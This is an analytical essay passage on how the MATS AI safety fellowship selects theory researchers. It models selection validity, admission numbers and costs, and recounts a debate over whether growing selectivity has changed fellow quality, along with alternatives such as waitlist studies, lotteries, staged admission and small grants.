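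The organizers' main regret was that fellows had written up little of their progress for others by the end of the summer. They suspected that academic habits made fellows hold out for a paper when a forum post would have brought criticism sooner. Counting outputs in September would have missed most of the progress the organizers saw. That progress may not have been real, though, because the organizers had a stake in the program and no outside reader checked their view.

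### What a job or a paper measures

Hiring managers told MATS that whether a researcher gets a job depends partly on whether the employer has someone to supervise them. Few organizations employ conceptual researchers, so an excellent theorist may take an experimental job because that is the job available. A survey counts this as a success for the program, but it isn't evidence that the mentor judged the fellow's theoretical ability correctly. Conversely, Larsen stopped doing theory, apparently because he changed his mind about what was most important, and this doesn't mean that Wentworth or Soares misjudged him.

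"Independent research" is the most ambiguous answer a theorist can give in an alumni survey, because it could describe someone with a three-year grant and their own agenda or someone who has had no reply to 20 job applications. In MATS's follow-up of its spring 2024 extension, 33 percent were pursuing independent research and 17 percent had not found a job. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had been applying for years for AI safety jobs that fit their constraints, and found short-term grants too stressful to try again. We can learn about the job market and this person's circumstances from that answer, but not about their ability.

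Papers take longer in conceptual work than in experimental work. Suppose the time to a first paper averages 10 months for experimental fellows and 30 months for theorists, and that each fellow's chance of finishing stays the same every month until they finish. After a year, 70 percent of the experimental fellows will have a paper, compared with 33 percent of the theorists, even if the two groups are equally good. After five years, nearly 100 percent of the experimental fellows and 86 percent of the theorists will have one. A program that checks after one year could wrongly conclude that its theory mentors choose fellows badly.

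Counting papers also gives the wrong incentive. A fellow who spends two years finding out that an attractive definition of a safe agent can't work may produce only one forum post, while another could publish three small theorems about a definition that nobody will use. Conference reviewers would probably prefer the theorems because they can check the proofs.

### Why a survey of fellows can't test selection

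A mentor could not learn from an alumni survey whether the program had chosen the right people, even if every alumnus answered and the survey measured conceptual work fairly. Suppose 70 percent of the people one program admits would have gone into alignment anyway, and the program raises this to 75 percent. Another program raises it from 30 percent to 75 percent. Both surveys would show 75 percent, but the first program is good at finding committed people and does little for them, while the second changes many careers.

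Asking alumni what they would have done without the program helps only a little. A fellow who credits MATS with a paper can't know what they would have written without it, and people who enjoyed a program tend to give it too much credit. The survey also leaves out everyone the program rejected. If 75 percent of the rejected applicants also went into alignment, the selection would have achieved nothing by that measure.

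### Following the waiting list

MATS could learn much more by also following people it did not admit. It could start with the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026 and the 63 on the waiting list. A study could collect each person's public work after two years and again after five, and remove names, acknowledgments and any mention of a fellowship. Three readers who don't know who was admitted would then grade each piece, and the study would drop any grade from a reader who reported recognizing the author. It should report separately on people with no public work, since some of them will be doing good research inside a company.

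Comparing offered with waitlisted applicants has the same flaw as the two imaginary programs. If the offered group does better, either the mentors chose well or the program helped. A cleaner test compares waitlisted applicants with the 615 people in the unsigned analysis who reached the streams but whom no mentor ranked. Neither group attended, so a difference between them can't come from ten or twelve weeks of mentoring. It would mostly reflect the mentors' judgment, although being waitlisted may also encourage people to try again. Some people in both groups will join a later cohort, and the study should still count them by their first result. Dropping them would remove the most persistent people from the waiting list and make the mentors look worse than they are.

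Sample sizes limit what such a study could find. The table gives the smallest true difference in quality, in standard deviations, that each comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting. It assumes three readers whose individual grades correlate at 0.3, as in earlier examples, and the conventional 5 percent significance test. With a difference of 0.58, a randomly chosen member of the better group would be better than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 66 percent of the time, which is an AUC of 0.66.

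| Comparison, summer 2026 | Number of people | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Offered and waitlisted | 126 and 63 | 0.58 |
| The same, among those who ticked Theory | 36 and 39 | 0.86 |
| Waitlisted and unranked | 63 and 615 | 0.49 |
| The same, among those who ticked Theory | 39 and 154 | 0.67 |

Suppose mentors' judgments correlate at 0.3 with the quality of later work among everyone who reached the streams. If the program itself had no effect, the offered group's later work would be only about 0.2 standard deviations better than the waitlisted group's, because mentors thought well of both. The waitlisted group's work would be about 0.38 standard deviations better than the unranked group's. One cohort would probably be too small to detect either difference. Two cohorts would be enough to detect the second, but detecting the first would take about eight.

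For applicants who ticked Theory, comparing the waitlisted with the unranked would take about four cohorts, or a little over a year at the current rate of intake. Many of these people also applied to empirical streams, so a study limited to true theory applicants would need more cohorts. Each cohort would include about 230 people whose work had to be read. If three readers each spent an hour on each person's work, every round of reading would take nearly 700 hours in total, or more than four months of full-time work.

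Measuring the program's effect requires a different comparison. When a mentor has no preference between two candidates for the last place, the program could choose by lot, and any later difference between winners and losers would then come from the program or from chance. The result would still depend on what the losers do instead. Angrist, Pathak and Zarate, in *Choice and Consequence*, studied applicants around the admission cutoffs of Chicago's selective public schools. Among applicants favored by affirmative action, they found no gains in reading and losses in mathematics. They trace the schools' effects to where applicants without an offer enrolled. If most people who lose a MATS lottery join another good fellowship, equal results would mean only that the two programs are about equally good.

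## Admitting few or many: the cost of each mistake

A rejected applicant who finds no other program may leave the field, leaving no research for a follow-up study to assess. The number of good theorists a program loses this way depends on how many people it admits and how well it selects them. We can estimate it roughly with a few assumptions.

### How many of the ten ablest get in

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 57 places, an offer rate close to that of MATS for summer 2026. Suppose also that ability and selection scores both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. The top 57 applicants then score above 1.58, and the ten most able of the 1,000 have an average ability of about 2.64.

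If the predictive validity of the score is 0.3, toward the lower end of what hiring research finds for good methods, people with ability 2.64 score 0.3 × 2.64 = 0.79 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.95. The cutoff is (1.58 − 0.79) / 0.95 = 0.83 standard deviations above that average, and about 20 percent of people with this ability will reach it. So about two of the ten get in.

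At a validity of 0.5, the same person scores 1.32 on average and needs to do only 0.30 standard deviations better than expected to get in. The chance of that is about 38 percent, so roughly four of the ten are admitted. A lottery gives everyone a 5.7 percent chance and admits 0.57 of the ten on average. The table gives the results of this calculation done separately for each of the ten, and for larger intakes from the same 1,000 applicants.

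| Expected number of the ten ablest admitted | 57 places | 114 places | 228 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Validity 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Validity 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |

The usual version of this calculation, which Taylor and Russell published in 1939, finds the share of admitted people who will succeed. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the formula. If success means being one of the ten, that share is 3.6 percent for a test with a validity of 0.3 and 1 percent for a lottery. The 3.6 percent makes the test look useless on its own, but it looks quite good compared with the lottery's 1 percent. The test also lowers the chance of admitting none of the ten to about 10 percent, from about 56 percent with the lottery.

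The real figures may be worse. If a test separates weak applicants from good ones but not good from excellent, it would admit fewer of the ten than its overall validity implies. The calculation also leaves out able people who never apply.

### How much depends on unequal contributions

Losing eight of the ten ablest applicants matters little if they would have contributed about as much as the people admitted instead. It matters more if each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies a person's contribution by 2.7. The top ten would then account for about 9 percent of everything the 1,000 applicants could contribute. A program with 57 places would capture about 10 percent of that total at a validity of 0.3 and 14 percent at 0.5, compared with 5.7 percent by lottery.

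If each standard deviation multiplies contributions by 7.4, the top ten account for about 37 percent of the total. The program captures 16 percent at a validity of 0.3 and 28 percent at 0.5. Careful selection therefore matters a lot if a handful of theorists will do most of the useful work, but a crude test is acceptable if contributions are fairly even.

Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for conceptual alignment research. Descriptions of the field's agendas tend to name the same few people, which suggests high inequality, but fame is also unequal for reasons unrelated to ability.

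The same model also applies to the size of the intake. With the milder inequality and a validity of 0.3, the first 57 people account for 10 percent of the total and the next 57 for 8.2 percent. At a validity of 0.5, the shares are 14 and 10 percent. When selection is weak, the next people on the list are nearly as good as those just above them, so a program that thinks its current fellows are worth their cost should probably think the next 57 are too.

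### What a place costs, and what an application costs

At a validity of 0.3, doubling the intake from 57 to 114 admits about 1.3 more of the ten most able applicants, or one for every 45 extra places. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, as well as housing, meals and travel. Theorists need little computing, but stipends alone for 45 fellows come to $675,000. At ten hours of one-to-one meetings each, those fellows also need 450 hours of mentors' time.

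Raising validity from 0.3 to 0.5 would let a program admit more of the ten (about 1.8) without adding places. But no study shows how to reach 0.5 for conceptual work, and a program can't simply pay for higher validity as it can for more places.

Selection also burdens applicants, mostly by taking up unpaid hours. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending about 60 hours applying to seven programs. The MATS application took 22 hours, 13 of them on questions for particular streams, and led to no offer. The application to Astra, a fellowship at the Constellation research center in Berkeley, took 17.5 hours and led to an offer. ERA, another fellowship, made an offer after only 3.5 hours. It used a two-hour form, a recorded five-minute answer to a question the applicant had 30 seconds to think about, and an hour-long interview with many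 abstract questions. yeedrag liked ERA's process best because the questions made them think harder about their own views.

Those applications were mostly for empirical work, and theory problems can take longer. MATS's *Program Overview* for an earlier intake warned that some mentors wanted applicants to spend up to about ten hours on their selection problems. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, from the same period, mentions a mentor who was interviewing nine of 200 candidates for one place. If all 200 had spent ten hours on a problem, they would have spent 2,000 hours in total, five times what the successful applicant would work in a ten-week fellowship.

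Screening in stages saves much of this time. In summer 2026 only 804 of the 2,203 applicants went on to the streams. If the first form took everybody an hour and a half and those 804 spent another 18 hours each, as yeedrag did, the total was about 18,000 hours. Asking all 2,203 to complete both stages would have taken about 43,000. But screening in stages also means that most rejections are based on the evidence that takes the least time to collect.

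Programs can also share evidence or wait to ask for it. Astra accepted the coding scores and references that applicants had already given MATS, and ERA asked for references only after its first round. Theory streams at different fellowships could share one long problem and its grades, though a grader's mistake would then affect an applicant at every fellowship that used the grade.

Admitting the wrong person usually wastes only the money and hours spent on them. Weak theory can waste more, because other people have to read it. If 30 researchers each spend four hours on a plausible argument before somebody finds the flaw, they have spent 120 hours on it, about twelve times as long as the mentor spent with its writer. A wrong argument that nobody refutes may also mislead the next fellow. The model above omits these harms because it assumes that no one's contribution is negative.

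### The dispute over selectivity at MATS

In November 2025 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field needs more people who start organizations and training programs. He wrote that he did not really understand the worry that growth would dilute quality. He said programs such as MATS can keep their standards high even if outreach attracts many weak people, and that growth may not lower average quality because most smart people work elsewhere.

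One critic replied that standards are hard to keep when many people want to get past them. Rejected people feel entitled to a place and learn to look like what the judges want, which makes every later judgment less reliable. The critic compared this to a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and the sellers of good cars eventually leave.

Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years, and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants. He said the acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. The acceptance rate for mentors had fallen from 100 percent to 27 percent for winter 2026. The critic thought it very obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and said one would expect the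 acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the process. Kidd agreed that the falling rate did not refute the critic's view.

Both could be right about the numbers. If the validity of selection stayed at 0.3, admitting 33 percent of applicants gives fellows who average 0.33 standard deviations above the applicant mean in ability, and admitting 4.3 percent gives fellows who average 0.64 above it. MATS's greater selectivity therefore raises the average fellow by about 0.3 standard deviations. That gain disappears if the average applicant has become that much weaker, or if gaming has cut validity to about 0.16. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of how much either had changed.

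Kidd also said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and jobs after the program had consistently risen. The critic suspected that ratings rose because more mentors now want only machine learning skill, and asked for ratings broken down by mentor. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS data, average ratings in four successive cohorts stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, so any rise over that period was small.

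Kidd said MATS had improved at finding and placing researchers, mainly Iterators. Strong Connectors, the type conceptual work mainly needs, seemed to him to be a smaller share of each cohort, though he thought their number had generally grown with the program. He agreed that more and more mentors look for the ability to carry out research, usually in machine learning, rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy. He considered this a strength, and said most technical mentors the critic admired also thought people could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

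The critic accepted that people can often learn taste on the job but was unhappy about recruiting people who don't seem to care much about the risk of catastrophe. The critic added that programs that lead into large organizations will face pressure to produce people who carry out others' plans. An AI researcher who mentors at MATS cared less about motivation and more about whether fellows want to understand deeply how intelligence works. Most projects at the latest poster session had seemed shallow to him, and he had begun choosing fellows who would be happy to think for three months without producing much that others could recognize. An applicant with no technical background wrote that streams offering this were incredibly hard to find.

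In a reply to *AI safety undervalues founders* on LessWrong, someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth MATS cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The fourth had a few people who impressed them a lot, more than they saw in the eighth, but it also had more very incompetent people. This is one person's impression, but one would expect fewer bad fellows and fewer extraordinary ones if a program screened more carefully for a common standard. By the reasoning about unequal contributions, such a program could be worse for theory even if its average fellow is better.

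Another reply, which doesn't assume gaming, is that early cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, most of whom have already applied. If so, the first cohorts' head start explains part of what the critic saw.

One commenter accused MATS of pushing out almost all mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd said the complaint referred to two mentors, both of whom he thought did important research, and that it had been a tough decision informed by the mentor selection committee. The commenter later called the criticism low-effort and praised MATS as the most impressively well-run organization he had encountered, but he still thought that expanding a field mostly adds people who drift toward easier problems.

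Someone who helped MIRI recruit at its workshops between 2018 and 2020 said that the participant they most clearly influenced became interested in AI safety and, a few months later, left a job outside machine learning to work on making AI more capable at OpenAI. They still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm. But they worried that brief programs influence whole careers while their staff learn very little about the participants, and that the people easiest to influence quickly may also be the most easily confused.

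### A larger and cheaper program

Kidd suggested comparing MATS with the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is remote, part-time and unpaid. SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. He said he would bet that SPAR participants' average research impact was significantly lower, though he cautioned that the programs differ in other ways. The critic did not dispute this, and replied that MATS's selection is better than accepting everyone.

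The acceptance rate for that round was about 18 percent, according to yeedrag. If both programs selected from the same applicants with a validity of 0.3, SPAR's participants would average 0.44 standard deviations above the pool in ability, and those of a program admitting 5.7 percent would average 0.60 above it. Because this gap is small, a large difference in impact would have to come mostly from something else, such as full-time work, closer mentoring or a stronger pool of applicants. The program admitting 18 percent would also admit, on average, 4.5 of the ten most able applicants, compared with 2.1 for the program admitting 5.7 percent.

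A remote program suits theory better than experiments that need expensive computing, but people with full-time jobs have few long stretches to think about a hard definition. According to SPAR, mentors choose to give between two and ten hours a week, so admitting 300 participants costs little money but takes a lot of mentors' time.

SPAR's method is also uneven. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the most popular project in fall 2025 had 249 applications and the least popular had five. Thirteen percent of people who applied to one or two projects got in, compared with 33 percent of those who applied to six or more. Part of that difference may be because keener applicants apply to more projects, but an able person who applies only to the one project they care about clearly runs a bigger risk of rejection. Mistakes can also be administrative. SPAR at first rejected yeedrag from every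 project, which surprised the two mentors who had interviewed them. The cause seems to have been a misunderstanding of the selection mechanism, and SPAR then admitted yeedrag.

### Admitting in stages

A program can partly avoid choosing between few and many by admitting many people briefly and a few of them for longer. Suppose the program with 1,000 applicants uses its application score, with a validity of 0.3, to pick 214 people for a short trial. On average, five of the ten ablest applicants will be among them. If the trial has a validity of 0.5 and its errors differ from the application's, choosing the best 57 people from the trial keeps an average of 3.6 of the ten. Choosing 57 after a trial of all 1,000 would keep 3.8. So the program gets nearly all of the benefit with about a fifth of the trials.

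This result depends on the figure of 0.5, which is a guess for conceptual work, and on the two stages' mistakes being unrelated. If the application and the trial both reward people who speak fluently, the trial will correct fewer of the application's mistakes. The trial also has to turn people down to correct mistaken admissions. About 75 percent of MATS fellows continue into the extension, which makes up about 60 percent of fellows' time in the program. A second stage that keeps three quarters of people can correct only a few of the first stage's mistakes.

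### Drawing lots among near-equals

Some research funders use a lottery to choose among applications that reviewers can't separate, and a fellowship could do the same with little effect on how many of the ablest applicants it admits. If the program admits its top 28 scorers and fills the other 29 places by lottery from the next 58, the expected number of the ten ablest applicants admitted falls from 2.05 to 1.98 at a validity of 0.3, and from 3.8 to 3.6 at a validity of 0.5.

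In exchange, mentors no longer spend hours deciding whether someone should be 55th or 60th. Applicants who lose know that chance decided it, and may be more willing to try again than people who think experts have judged them. The program can also compare lottery winners with losers, which would show what the fellowship does for people. But a lottery only moves the cutoff, so small differences will still decide the outcome for people near 86th place. And a theory mentor with three places, who will talk to each fellow every week for months, can reasonably refuse a fellow chosen by lottery. Lotteries seem better suited to the early stages, such as deciding which middling applicants get a trial.

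### Encouraging people to reapply

About a quarter of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before, and mentors ranked them at more than twice the rate of newcomers. Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as newcomers to reach the empirical streams, and once there they were about 1.8 times as likely to get on a mentor's list. These counts, from the unsigned analysis, don't support its explanation that the difference comes mostly from getting through the early stages. The counts are rough, because one part of the analysis gives 791 people at the empirical-stream stage and another gives 638.

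Among those who reached the streams, returning applicants had almost the same average composite score as newcomers (2.51 and 2.44). So mentors were responding to something the composite doesn't capture, which might be clearer thinking about AI safety, a better idea of how to apply, or a mentor's memory of last year's interview. The form had no question about which earlier cohort people had applied to or how far they had got, so the data can't be used to separate improvement from persistence.

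If selection has a validity of 0.3, an applicant among the ten ablest has about a 20 percent chance of admission per attempt. MATS now has three intakes a year, and three independent attempts would raise this chance to about 50 percent. Attempts are only partly independent, though, because the applicant has the same referees and résumé each time. If everyone reapplies, each intake also has more applicants for the same places. Reapplying helps most if people who narrowly missed try again and people who were far from admission do not, which requires telling applicants how close they came, as Bol and colleagues suggest for grants.

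*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes earlier rejections that the applicant attributed mostly to a lack of relevant research experience. SPAR tells rejected applicants that the gap between them and those accepted can be small and that many simply need to try again. Kidd, writing when MATS accepted about 15 percent of applicants, said many of those it rejected were very proficient. Reapplying also gives late developers another chance.

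Kidd's critic leans the other way, and had just published a post called "Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out". On this view, people who build their identity around a field that keeps rejecting them may become its adversaries. That is a reason to be honest with applicants who have little chance, but a poor reason to discourage near misses, whom a noisy test has rejected almost by chance.

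### Small grants with a later review

Conceptual research needs little equipment, so a program could fund many people for a month and read their work before committing to more. If 214 people got $5,000 each, the grants would cost $1.07 million, as much as the stipends for 71 MATS places. If two reviewers each spent an hour and a half on every recipient, reading a short paper and questioning its writer, they would need about 640 hours in total.

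The best objection comes from Kidd's remarks. He thinks that becoming a researcher often takes an apprenticeship with one of a small group of mentors, and that for many rejected applicants independent research is a worse option than the program. Someone working alone with $5,000 may spend the month on a problem that a mentor could have shown within an hour to be solved or hopeless. One or two conversations with a mentor per person during the month would prevent much of this, and would take 200 to 400 hours in total.

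A program would also have to decide in advance how many grants to renew, because reviewers who have read a promising but unfinished argument will nearly always want to see it finished.
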